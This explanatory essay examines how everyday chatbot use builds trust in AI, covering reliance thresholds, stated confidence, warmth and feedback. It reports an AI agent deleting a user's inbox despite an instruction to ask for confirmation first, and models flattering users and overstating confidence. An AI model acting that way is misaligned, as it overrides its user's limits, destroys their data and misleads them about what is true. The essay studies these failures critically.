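# How everyday chatbot use shapes trust in AI, and why that trust misleads when the stakes are higher

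## What overtrust means and when relying on AI is justified

Overtrust in artificial intelligence (AI) means trusting a system more than its performance on a task justifies. Engineers and psychologists studied overtrust in autopilots and industrial controls long before chatbots were common. It became an everyday problem after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, because many people now judge what AI can do by chatting with it about minor matters, and then bring it more important ones.

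Suppose a woman has used a chatbot for some months to polish emails and suggest recipes, with good results. She then asks it whether she can take ibuprofen while she is on the blood thinner warfarin, a combination that raises the risk of serious bleeding. It gives a clear answer in the same friendly prose as the recipes, and she acts on it. A few weeks later she connects an AI agent to her inbox and lets it sort, answer and delete her mail. The answer may be right and the agent may do the job well. But months of emails and recipes gave her very little evidence about either task, and a mistake in either can do far more harm than a bad recipe.

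A chatbot returns text, and nothing further happens until the reader acts. An agent carries out a task by taking a series of actions, such as sending messages or deleting files, so its mistakes can take effect before anyone has seen them.

### Trust, reliance and automation bias

Trust is a person's belief that a system will do a given task well enough to depend on it. Reliance is acting on the system's output, whatever the person believes about it. The distinction comes from research on automation. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, defines trust as the attitude that an agent, either a person or a machine, will help someone achieve their goals under uncertainty and vulnerability. This is a little broader than a belief, since an attitude includes feeling. In their account, beliefs about the machine feed the attitude, the attitude shapes an intention to use the machine, and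 the intention leads to use if circumstances allow.

Circumstances often keep people from acting on their trust. An operator can trust a machine and leave it off because switching it on takes more effort than it saves. The woman with the sore back could also doubt the chatbot and still follow its answer because the pharmacy has closed. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) lists saving time, reducing workload and curiosity about what a system can do among the reasons people rely on AI. So researchers can't establish what people will do with AI's answers from a survey of how much they trust it, or what people believed from a log of what they did.

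People can trust automation too much or too little. Lee and See describe pilots who trusted their autopilot and failed to take over as it crashed their Airbus A320, and the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, who let a faulty navigation system carry the ship off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. They also describe paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit of automation. The operators showed undertrust (Lee and See call it distrust), which means trusting a system less than its performance on the task justifies. One source of undertrust is algorithm aversion, the tendency to stop using an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake.

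Calibration is the match between how often a person expects a system to be right and how often it is right. A single calibration figure per person can mislead because it can hide overtrust on particular topics. Suppose a chatbot answers 90 questions about the household and 10 about medicines, and gets all of the household questions right but only half of the medicine questions. Someone who expects it to be right 95% of the time is perfectly calibrated over all 100 questions, but overtrusts it on medicines by 45 percentage points. This person's trust lacks what Lee and See call functional specificity, which means that trust tracks the abilities of particular functions instead of the system as a whole. Functional specificity is hard to achieve with a chatbot because recipes and drug advice appear in the same text box.

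Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output over other evidence, or to stop looking for other evidence. It is a habit in how people weigh evidence, whereas overtrust is too high an opinion of the system. If the leaflet in the warfarin box warns against ibuprofen and the woman follows the chatbot anyway, she shows automation bias. If she has no leaflet and thinks too well of the chatbot, she overtrusts it but hasn't dismissed any other evidence. Researchers use the term loosely. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, a human factors paper, describes inappropriate reliance in general as a form of automation bias, while Ibrahim and colleagues treat the bias as one of several causes of overreliance. The narrower use is more helpful because the two problems need different remedies, and showing people more evidence does little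 if they have stopped looking at it.

Overreliance is the behavior that overtrust tends to produce. Ibrahim and colleagues describe it as adopting a wrong output, or delegating to a system when doing so is undesirable. Experiments usually measure it by having people answer a question, showing them the AI's answer, and letting them revise. The "switch fraction" is how often people abandon their first answer for the AI's. For numerical estimates, "weight of advice" is how far people move toward the AI's answer. Someone who guesses 100, sees the AI's answer of 200 and settles on 150 has a weight of one half. Agreement with the AI is a poorer measure because it also counts people who would have given the same answer alone. None of these measures fits a long chat well, because a person may accept the structure of an answer, reject one fact in it and ask three follow-up questions.

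### The reliance threshold

How good does a system have to be before relying on it makes sense? That depends on what a mistake costs. Let p be the probability that the output is correct, G the gain from acting on a correct output and L the loss from acting on a wrong one. Set the value of leaving the output alone at zero. Relying then brings, on average,

p × G − (1 − p) × L.

Relying is worth it when this is above zero, that is, when p × G is greater than (1 − p) × L. Adding p × L to both sides gives p × (G + L) > L, and so

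p > L / (G + L).

The right-hand side is the reliance threshold, the probability of a correct output above which relying on the system is worth the risk. If a mistake does as much harm as a success does good (L = G), the threshold is 50%, and if it does 99 times as much harm (L = 99G), the threshold is 99%. Someone who correctly believes that a system is right 90% of the time is therefore justified in relying on it in the first case but not in the second.

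| Loss from a wrong output | Reliance threshold | Average result of relying at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| G | 50% | gain of 0.8G |
| 4G | 80% | gain of 0.5G |
| 9G | 90% | break-even |
| 99G | 99% | loss of 9G |

The last row shows that a person can know exactly how often a system is right and still make a bad decision. Trust is the belief that a system will do a task well enough to depend on it, so people can overtrust by overestimating how often the system is right or by underestimating how often it needs to be right. The second error is easy to make when someone moves from asking about recipes to asking about medicines in the same chat window.

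A 99% threshold is also very hard to verify from experience. To be 95% confident that a system errs on fewer than 1% of questions of some kind, a person would need to check about 300 independent answers and find no mistakes, which nobody does at home for drug interactions. Accuracy can also vary a lot within one field. *Artificial Intelligence for Medicines Information*, a scoping review, cites one study in which GPT-4 reached about 84% on drug dosage recommendations and another in which ChatGPT scored 50% on the kind of inquiries a drug information center handles. Those models are long out of date, so the figures are weak evidence about current chatbots, but a user who had seen only one of the two tasks would have badly misjudged accuracy on the other.

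The formula assumes that a person can leave the output alone and that doing so has a known value. The woman with the sore back can simply skip the ibuprofen. But sometimes a person has to act, and must choose between the AI's answer and their own guess. If their guess is right with probability q, and the gains and losses are the same whichever they follow, they should follow the AI whenever p is greater than q. An answer that is 70% likely to be right is better than a guess that is 50% likely to be right, however high the stakes are. This fits the three influences on reliance that Ibrahim and colleagues take from earlier work: how likely people think the model is to be correct, how likely they think they are to be correct themselves, and what they stand to gain or lose.

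Checking also affects whether reliance is justified. Suppose a check takes time and effort worth C and catches every error before it does harm. Relying with a check then brings p × G − C on average, which is better than relying blindly whenever C is less than (1 − p) × L. When p is 90% and L = 99G, blind reliance loses 9G on average, while checked reliance brings a net gain if C is less than 0.9G. A phone call to a pharmacist probably meets that condition. When L = G, a check is worth making only if C is less than 0.1G, which is why few people fact-check a recipe and why they are mostly right not to.

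The inbox part of the example happened to Summer Yue, who works on AI safety and alignment at Meta. In February 2026 she described how an agent built with the tool OpenClaw had deleted mail from her inbox after she told it to ask for confirmation first. It deleted the entire inbox according to Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, and hundreds of emails according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. The agent had worked for weeks on a test inbox, which Yue wrote had made her "overconfident". Switching to her real inbox changed both sides of the inequality. The threshold rose, because a wrong deletion does almost no harm in a test inbox but can do much more in a real one. The agent's reliability fell, because in the real inbox it lost her original instruction. This single anecdote gives no failure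 rate, but it shows that weeks of real success on a low-stakes task did not justify trusting the agent with a higher-stakes one.

Applying the threshold means judging a decision by what the person could know beforehand. For open-ended uses of chatbots, Ibrahim and colleagues propose judging reliance by its outcome instead. Reliance is appropriate if the person achieved what they wanted, and overreliance if they did not. Outcomes are easier to observe than probabilities, but this definition also counts lucky decisions as appropriate. Someone who accepts an answer that is 90% likely to be right when the stakes require 99% will be counted as relying appropriately nine times in ten.

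Better models could make some of this worry obsolete. If a task requires 99% accuracy and a system improves from 90% to 99.5% on it, relying on the system becomes sensible, and people who still refuse are making a mistake. Ibrahim and colleagues respond that as systems improve, their remaining errors look more convincing and are harder to detect. That is plausible, but theirs is a position paper, and they acknowledge the objection that broad evidence of harm from overreliance is lacking, which they attribute partly to a lack of good measures. Even with better models, a user deciding whether to rely on one needs to know its accuracy on the task at hand, not just its average accuracy.

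### What people use chatbots for

Most of what people know about that accuracy comes from ordinary use. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users. The most detailed account of what they do is *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), which used automated classifiers to sort messages from about 1.1 million conversations on consumer accounts. In June 2025, 73% of messages were unrelated to paid work, up from 53% a year earlier. Practical guidance, writing and seeking information made up nearly 80% of use. Emails fall under writing and recipes under seeking information, so the woman in the example is a fairly typical user. About two thirds of writing requests asked ChatGPT to modify text the user had supplied, a task where the user already knows what the result should say.

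The study leaves out business accounts, so it understates work use, and the mix of uses varies by country. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a separate study of India, Brazil, Nigeria and Pakistan, personal use made up 55 to 64% of conversations, with coursework counted separately. In *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia*, Ma, Gero and colleagues (2026) classified most of 37,845 Australian conversations as work-related. But they counted academic and general productivity tasks as work, and their data came from people who agreed to share their chats in return for free access, so the difference between Australia and the other four countries may be smaller than it looks. In more recent figures from OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), the same three uses are the most common worldwide.

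People also use chatbots for more kinds of tasks over time. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), users sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start, and had tried twice as many distinct tasks. OpenAI's explanation, quoted by CTV News, is that people use the technology "more deeply" as they "gain confidence" in it. Growing trust may well be one reason, but message counts measure only use. Chatterji and colleagues attribute similar growth in their own data to better models and to users slowly discovering what the existing ones could do. Whatever the reason, a typical user keeps trying tasks they have never used the system for.

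People have credited programs with understanding on much weaker evidence. The earliest well-known case is ELIZA, which the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1966. Its most famous script imitated a psychotherapist by picking keywords out of what the user typed and turning them into questions. Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. He had warned in the original paper that the illusion of understanding is easy to create, and that people might then credit such a program with judgment.

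## How a chatbot's manner shapes first impressions of its competence

ELIZA's way of writing led its users to think it understood them, and someone new to a modern chatbot has little else to judge it by. The woman asking about warfarin can't check the pharmacology herself, so she relies on how fluent and long the answer is, how confident and friendly it sounds, and whether it fits what she already believed. A cue like this helps her only if it is more common in right answers than in wrong ones. If it is equally common in both, it raises her trust in everything the chatbot writes without helping her spot the answer she shouldn't act on.

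### Fluency, length and consistency

Between people, fluency is decent evidence of knowledge. Someone who can write three clear paragraphs about drug interactions usually knows something about them. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, trace this inference back to Descartes, who held that using words aptly in any situation was the only reliable outward sign of thought. They argue that large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, break the link between fluency and thought. They call the resulting illusion "linguistic pareidolia". Pareidolia is the tendency to see faces in clouds, and the linguistic kind is seeing a mind in text that resembles what minds produce. The paper is a conceptual review and doesn't estimate how much the illusion adds to trust. But fluency is a poor guide to a model's accuracy, because a model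 writes wrong answers as fluently as right ones.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well people can tell from the prose alone whether a model's answer is correct. In their first experiment, 122 people in the United States each read a model's answers to 40 questions, with the explanations it gave by default, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions. All three models are now old. The researchers compared people's estimates with the model's internal confidence, the probability it computes for its answer, which users don't normally see.

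They used the area under the curve (AUC) to measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. Adding ten points to every rating leaves the AUC unchanged because the order stays the same.

| Model and questions | AUC of the model's internal confidence | AUC of readers' estimates |
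|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' internal confidence was a usable guide to their accuracy, and most of that information never reached the reader.

People also overestimated how often the models were right on the multiple-choice questions, but the choice of questions weakens this result. To cover the whole range of model confidence, the researchers included a larger share of hard questions than the full exam set contains, and the models got only about half of the chosen questions right. Anyone who expected the models to perform as they usually do would therefore have overestimated their accuracy. The readers' low AUC is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on what average accuracy they expected.

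A second experiment, with 179 people, varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. For GPT-3.5, long explanations had a median of 115 words and short ones 34. Bare answers were a single sentence of about nine words giving the answer and a level of certainty. People trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than bare answers, but the longer explanations didn't make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The AUC, which measures that ability, was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare answers, and the statistical analysis favored no real difference.

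Trusting the model still made sense for most of these participants. When they had to answer the multiple-choice questions themselves, they picked the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time. They knew too little about the subjects to do better alone, which is also why an explanation could impress them even if they learned nothing from it.

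Readers are less likely to agree with an answer that contradicts itself, a flaw they can notice without outside knowledge. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, gave 604 people eight hard factual questions with answers from a fictitious system called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong and half contradicted themselves, in every combination. One answer said both that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal and that diving there was completely banned. Participants agreed with Theta 85% of the time when its answer was consistent and 62% of the time when it wasn't. They agreed with 71% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones, which was not a reliable difference. So people do read critically, but looking for contradictions can't reveal that a consistent answer is wrong.

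### Does a model's stated confidence mean anything?

A user who doubts an answer can ask the chatbot how sure it is, but the reply is a different measure from the internal confidence that Steyvers and colleagues studied. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication* (2025), a review, separates explicit methods, which prompt a model to state its certainty in words or percentages, from implicit ones, which estimate it in other ways. It gives this variety of methods as one reason studies disagree about whether models can recognize their own limits.

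A chatbot's stated confidence can differ a lot from its accuracy in medicine. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, every model tested on 2,487 US medical exam questions rated its confidence above 80 out of 100, whether its answers were right or wrong. The probabilities the models assigned to their answers were also high, but they were significantly more likely to exceed 80% when the answer was right.

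A chatbot can state high confidence almost as often when it is wrong as when it is right. *Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure Examination* reports that Gemini 2.0 Pro got 205 of 237 questions right, or 86.5%. It gave a confidence score of 8 or more to 204 of its right answers and to 30 of its 32 wrong ones. Of these high-confidence answers, 87.2% were right, so learning that Gemini was confident should have raised someone's estimate that an answer was right by less than one percentage point. Low confidence was more informative, since two of the three answers with lower scores were wrong, but it was too rare to flag the other 30 errors.

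*Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) compared chatbots' confidence with people's. The researchers used ChatGPT, Gemini (called Bard at first) and two Claude models through the ordinary chat interface. The chatbots and human participants predicted football results and Oscar winners, identified sketches in a game like Pictionary, and answered trivia questions whose answers weren't online. Both groups forecast their scores, rated their confidence in each answer, and estimated their scores again at the end.

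The chatbots were about as overconfident as the people. In *The overconfidence of LLMs*, a Psychonomic Society podcast interview, Cash says the chatbots' confidence in each answer was "slightly less bad" than people's at picking out the right ones. The clearest difference came after the task, when people who had done worse than they expected lowered their estimates, while the chatbots tended to become more overconfident if they changed at all. Bittel reports in *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, a Carnegie Mellon article on the study, that Gemini predicted it would identify about 10 of 20 sketches, identified fewer than one on average, and then estimated that it had identified 14.4.

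Cash and colleagues chose highly uncertain tasks. When a chatbot can look up the answer, Cash and Oppenheimer expect both its answer and its confidence to be fine. But people also ask chatbots for forecasts and judgment calls. Oppenheimer once asked GPT which outlets had a better than 30% chance of accepting an op-ed, followed its advice, and had a success rate closer to 5%. Cash still advises asking for a confidence level on important questions, because low stated confidence is a good reason not to trust the answer. The nursing exam figures support this advice, provided that people don't take high confidence as reassurance.

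The problem is worse on harder questions. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on six sets of questions and found that their stated confidence averaged 88% while their accuracy was 79%. The models were most overconfident on hard material, such as logic problems from the law school admission test, and mostly underconfident on easy science questions, a pattern also seen in people. One test asked the models to guess a person's age at death from sex and current age, and to state the chance that the guess was close. When "close" meant within a year, their stated chance averaged 34%, but the true chance was under 10%. Because stated confidence falls too little as questions get harder, a chatbot's answer to a hard question can sound almost as reliable as its answer to an easy one.

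Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, show signs of improvement. On that age test, their confidence averaged 53.5% and they scored 54.2%, while the chat models' confidence averaged 66.5% and they scored 52.8%. These averages can hide overconfidence on some questions and underconfidence on others, but the reasoning models' confidence also responded much better to difficulty. All 11 models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may well do better still. However, the age test is an unusually favorable case, because the question itself makes clear how hard it is, which a question about two drugs doesn't.

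Better wording could close some of the gap between a model's internal confidence and the confidence readers perceive. In the second experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, people trusted answers worded with "I am not sure" much less than those worded with "I am sure". The researchers then simulated a model whose wording matched its internal confidence by keeping only the ratings people had given when the two matched. In those ratings, people's estimates were better calibrated, and people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, though. Learning that an answer is doubtful doesn't give a person a better one, so the benefit would come where they can look elsewhere or decide not to act.

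### Warmth, conversation and flattery

A chatbot's friendly manner changes how credible people find its medical claims, even though friendliness has no obvious connection to whether the claims are true. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar had 477 people try what they believed was a new AI health assistant. Each person submitted one prompt from a prepared set and got false information from either a more or a less conversational version of the assistant. One of the claims was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. People who got the more conversational version trusted it more.

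Their explanation involves what they call the negative machine heuristic, a rule of thumb that machines are mechanical, can't make subjective judgments and can't detect emotions. In their account, a conversational reply raises trust by keeping this rule from coming to mind. The researchers randomly assigned the conversational style but not the heuristic, so the heuristic's role is less certain than the overall effect of style on trust. If they are right, people trust a chatbot's claim about chemotherapy more because the chatbot seems less cold and rigid, which is an odd reason to trust a medical claim.

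The experiment also varied whether people could verify the answer. Some saw only a small icon warning that the information might be wrong, some had to click a verification button before going on, some could choose to click it, and some had no such option. Nearly half of those with a choice clicked, according to *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026), a Penn State article about the study. The icon alone made no difference, and trust fell only among people who clicked the button. Those who chose to click may already have been more skeptical, so the group that had to click is a better test of how checking affects trust.

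Because everyone in this experiment received false information, lower trust was always an improvement. Most of a real chatbot's answers are right, and a friendlier style may raise trust in true and false answers alike, while a check may make people doubt both. The experiment can't distinguish a general rise in trust from a loss of judgment, but it does show that the effect can appear after a single exchange. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) likewise found in *The Decision to Verify* that a warm style made people agree more with a chatbot's wrong answers, even when they had fact-checking tools.

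A chatbot can also please its users by agreeing with them or flattering them, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. If a model agrees with people whether they are right or wrong, its agreement is no evidence that they are right, but people seem to value it anyway. Cheng, Lee and colleagues found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict of their own, people rated sycophantic responses as higher in quality and trusted the sycophantic model more. They also became more convinced that they had been in the right.

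Carro's *Flattering to Deceive* (2024), a smaller experiment with 100 participants, found the opposite effect on trust. People who used a version of ChatGPT built to be sycophantic trusted it less than others trusted the standard version. The results may differ because Carro's participants could check what the model told them, whereas nobody can look up who was right in a quarrel. If so, flattery increases trust when people can't check the answers, and would be most misleading on those questions.

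### Reading about an AI and talking to one

In an experiment reported in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, Druga and colleagues, 2024), people chose AI products described in human-like terms about as often as those described plainly. Critics of AI hype often argue that journalists and companies lead readers to expect too much of a model by writing that it "thinks" or "decides". The paper calls this anthropomorphization by description, as opposed to anthropomorphization by design, where the system itself behaves like a person. The researchers asked 954 people to choose between pairs of fictitious products, such as two legal advisers or two tutoring apps. In each pair, one product, chosen at random, was described in human-like terms and the other was not. Asked which they would trust for their own use, people picked the human-like description 2,544 times (51%) and the plain one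 2,441 times, which was not a statistically significant difference from an even split.

Some systems differed from the average. People leaned toward human-like descriptions of recommendation systems and personal assistants, and in one of the two studies they leaned away from them for drones. Many also explained their choice by what could go wrong. One participant wrote about self-driving vehicles, "I would trust AI more to transport goods than people." These participants were reasoning about the reliance threshold, which seems to have mattered more to them than the verbs in the descriptions.

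Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested the same worry with longer texts. Their 815 participants read seven or eight pages about AI and answered survey questions before and after. One version stated that nobody fully understands how models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". For all but one outcome, the combined data favored no effect of the wording, and the remaining result was inconclusive. A short reading can still change minds, since a separate group who read articles about catastrophic risks from AI came away with a clearly worse view of its effect on society and less faith in safety testing.

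These null results are good evidence that a few human-like verbs in an article don't quickly change what readers think of AI. They are weaker evidence about trust in a chatbot's answers, because Hou and colleagues asked about matters such as job losses, loss of control and who is responsible when AI causes harm. Their closest question to competence was whether AI would match human doctors and teachers in 10 to 20 years. Participants didn't use an AI system in either experiment, and Hou and colleagues point out that repeated exposure over months could still have an effect.

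Chen and colleagues tested a stronger kind of description, a video of under five minutes that presented LLMs as machines, tools or companions. Another group saw no video. The companion video led people to credit LLMs with more mental capacities, such as intentions and the ability to remember things, but it didn't make them trust the output more. In the first of two studies, with 470 people, average trust was 4.3 on a seven-point scale after the companion video and 4.8 after the tool video. In the second study, 604 people answered questions with Theta's help, and overall reliance was nearly the same in every group, at 74 to 77%, though people who had watched the machine video relied less on Theta's contradictory answers. People can evidently credit a machine with a mind without expecting it to be right, and a video that explains what a tool is good for can do more to raise that expectation.

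Most of these results fit the explanation that some people read about an AI and others talked to one, but *User Judgment of an AI Model is Biased by its Description* (Chu, Karcz and colleagues, 2025) counts against it. In this experiment, 42 students did practice job interviews and later saw feedback that supposedly came from an AI, though human raters had produced it in the same way for everyone. Half the students read that a graduate student had built the model from 150 interview transcripts, and the other half read that Meta had built it as a deep neural network trained on 63 million news articles. All the students had to pass a short quiz on the description before they saw any feedback.

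The students who read about the Meta model gave themselves ratings closer to the system's and shifted their earlier ratings further toward it. They also reported more willingness to apply its advice. Their trust scores on a questionnaire were not significantly higher. People may defer to a system without reporting more trust in it, or the sample of 42 students may have been too small to detect a difference. The researchers ran six comparisons, and only the two results on ratings would remain significant after a strict correction for that number, but these are the results closest to behavior.

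Chu and colleagues changed the substance of the description. A developer's reputation and the amount of training data are at least plausible evidence of quality, even if news articles have little to do with job interviews. The articles on catastrophic risk also differed from the others in substance. The null results came from changing the wording while keeping the content the same. So people may discount style when they read about AI in general but respond to it when it comes with a particular answer that they have to accept or reject. This is a guess, because the experiments also measured different things. To test it, researchers would need one system that gives everyone the same right and wrong answers, and they would have to vary its description and conversational style separately.

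Chen and colleagues found that, among people who had watched the companion video, those who rated LLMs' cognitive capacities after answering questions with Theta gave an average of 5.4 out of 7, compared with 5.8 for those who gave their ratings before using it. The difference was similar among people who had watched the tool video, but it was not statistically significant across all groups combined. Using the system may therefore weaken some of the impression a video gives. But half of Theta's answers were wrong and half contradicted themselves, and users of an ordinary chatbot have far fewer visible mistakes to learn from.

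## Why everyday use reveals few of a model's errors

Chatbot users notice few mistakes, either because the model makes few or because they miss most of them. To tell which, they need ground-truth feedback, meaning they learn the correct answer after making a decision. The feedback has to come soon enough for them to connect it with the chatbot's answer, and it has to cover enough questions of the same kind.

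The woman asking about warfarin learns most about the chatbot's accuracy on tasks where a mistake would do her the least harm. She can judge its recipes because she eats the result, and its emails because she knows what she wanted to write. On drug interactions, the feedback she gets may mislead her. Someone who takes ibuprofen with warfarin for a few days will often come to no visible harm, so if the chatbot had wrongly told her that the combination was safe, a week without bleeding would seem to confirm the answer.

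### Why the correct answer seldom comes back

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons why feedback is rare outside the laboratory. The results of financial, dietary or career advice can take years to appear. A job application can fail for reasons unrelated to the chatbot that helped write it. Questions about history, politics or a quarrel with a friend may never get a settled answer.

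Personal advice has most of these problems at once. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025) reports that such advice did not improve people's well-being, though they readily followed it. The researchers could compare people who got advice with people who had a general conversation with a chatbot, but someone who follows a chatbot's advice about a difficult sister can't know how things would have gone if she had ignored it.

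People also tend to ask about things they don't know, which makes them poor judges of the answer. In *Vibe Visualizing* (2026), people with little experience of making charts used ChatGPT to make them, and rated their confidence in the output at 3.7 out of 5 and their satisfaction at 3.9. The researchers found 42 cases of unusable or less usable charts, and ChatGPT didn't flag a problem in any of them. Several participants saw its ability to follow their instructions as a reason to trust it, but some of those instructions were bad. One participant tried to reduce clutter by putting two variables on different axes, and ChatGPT followed the instruction and produced an unusable chart.

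Users can make up for missing feedback by checking answers, but many don't do it regularly. In a 2026 survey by the security company F-Secure, 89.5% of respondents accepted full or partial responsibility for verifying AI answers, and 70.1% said they checked them only sometimes, rarely or never. F-Secure sells security products, so it has an interest in such a result, but Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, found a broadly similar pattern among ChatGPT users in German-speaking countries. Of these users, 38% said they always checked, 51% checked selectively and 11% never did. The 38% is probably too high, since some people who claimed to check everything also admitted relying on ChatGPT's summaries without question.

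People in this survey often checked answers when a mistake would matter, which is a sensible way to save effort. Others decided by how the answer looked. "I only verify them if the answers seem wrong or unclear to me," one participant wrote. People who check this way will miss convincing errors, and because they notice only the clumsy ones, they will get the impression that the model's errors are easy to spot.

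People do take a chatbot's accuracy into account when they know it. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), participants rated how likely they were to recommend a chatbot after learning whether its answers had been correct. The average rating was 3.3 after correct answers and 1.6 after incorrect ones. Indicators meant to show how factual an answer was had no significant effect on these ratings once participants knew whether it was correct.

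### What 100 chats without a noticed error can show

Suppose someone has had 100 chats and never noticed an error. How high could the error rate still be? If each answer is wrong with probability e, independently of the others, and the user notices every error, then the chance of 100 chats without one is

(1 − e)^100.

This chance falls as e rises, and it reaches 5% when e is about 3%. Any higher error rate would make a clean record less than 5% likely, so 3% is the 95% upper bound. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper bound on an event's rate at roughly 3/n after n trials without the event.

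But the user has only observed that there were no *noticed* errors. If they notice a share d of the model's errors, the rate of noticed errors is d × e. The rule of three limits this product to 3/n, and dividing by d gives the bound on the true error rate:

e < 3 / (n × d).

If a user notices one error in five (d = 0.2) and notices none in 100 chats, the upper bound on the model's error rate is 3 / (100 × 0.2), or 15%.

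| Share of errors the user notices | Upper bound on the true error rate after 100 clean chats | Clean chats needed for a bound of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3% | 300 |
| One in two | 6% | 600 |
| One in five | 15% | 1,500 |
| One in ten | 30% | 3,000 |
| One in twenty | 60% | 6,000 |

These are upper bounds, and the true error rate may be far lower. A model that is wrong once in a thousand answers will also produce a clean record. But if the user notices one error in five, a model that is wrong once in ten answers could easily produce a clean record too. The user can't tell from experience which of the two models they have.

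One in five is an assumption made for the example, and users don't know their own figure. One participant in the survey by Ryser and colleagues said, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected." Users can also disagree with an answer without having noticed an error. People who used the fictitious system Theta disagreed with its right answers about as often as with its wrong ones.

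The calculation also assumes that all 100 chats were of the same kind. Suppose 95 were about emails and recipes and five were about medicines. Five chats are too few for the rule of three, and the exact formula puts the upper bound on the error rate for medicines at 45% even if the user notices every error. If the user notices only one error in five, there is no useful bound, because even if the chatbot got all five medicine questions wrong, the user would have about a one-in-three chance (0.8^5) of noticing none of the errors. The other 95 chats are not evidence about medicines unless the user has some reason to think that accuracy carries over from recipes.

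### Experiments with and without feedback

Jones and colleagues tested whether people can learn an AI's accuracy by talking to it. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and said how sure they were. They then discussed five of them with an advisor for up to five minutes each and answered again. In the first three experiments, the advisor was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, prompted to argue for an assigned answer as persuasively as it could, whether or not the answer was true.

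On the first four questions, the advisor was always right for some participants and always wrong for others. In two of the experiments, another group got an advisor that was right half of the time. On the fifth question, the advisor always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers counted how often people switched to its answer. The experiments tested how experience of an AI affects willingness to follow it, which is one step between casual use and serious error.

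In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after every conversation. On the fifth question, 95% adopted the advisor's answer if it had always been right, 80% if its record was mixed, and 61% if it had been wrong all four times. Students rated their likelihood of following this last advisor in real life at only 2.5 out of 7. Most still adopted its answer, probably because they felt very unsure about the fifth question.

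The second experiment repeated the first with 128 students and no feedback, and the effect of the advisor's record disappeared. Students adopted the advisor's answer 90% of the time if the advisor had always been right and 89% of the time if it had always been wrong.

The third experiment, with 420 students, made persuasion harder. The fifth question was now the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), so the advisor always argued for a false answer. The researchers also assigned feedback at random, which rules out differences in who was recruited as the cause of the earlier results.

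| Fifth question | Feedback on earlier answers | Switched to an advisor that had always been right | Switched to an advisor that had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One the participant was unsure about (Experiment 1) | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| One the participant was unsure about (Experiment 2) | No | 90% | 89% |
| One the participant was surest about and right on (Experiment 3) | Yes | 67% | 21% |
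| One the participant was surest about and right on (Experiment 3) | No | 38% | 48% |

With feedback, the advisor's record made a large difference (67% against 21%). Without feedback, the difference was in the opposite direction and was not statistically significant (38% against 48%).

With feedback, people relied more on the advisor that had been more accurate, and in that sense they were calibrated, as Jones and colleagues say. But the fifth piece of advice was false for everyone. Feedback helped people resist the advisor with the bad record but left them more open to the one with the good record, which persuaded two thirds of them to give up a correct answer they had been nearly certain of. Four correct answers in a row are weak evidence of reliability, because by the exact version of the calculation above, they are compatible with an error rate of up to 53%. A much longer run of success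 in her test inbox misled Summer Yue in the same way.

Another group in this experiment saw only a one-line hint that stated the answer without reasons. Hints persuaded far fewer people than conversations did (17% overall against 42%), but the source's record had much the same effect. With feedback, people followed hints from an accurate source 25% of the time and from an inaccurate one 6%. The simplest explanation is that people treat an AI's record as a cue, as they would a weather forecast's, and that fluent argument makes the AI more persuasive still.

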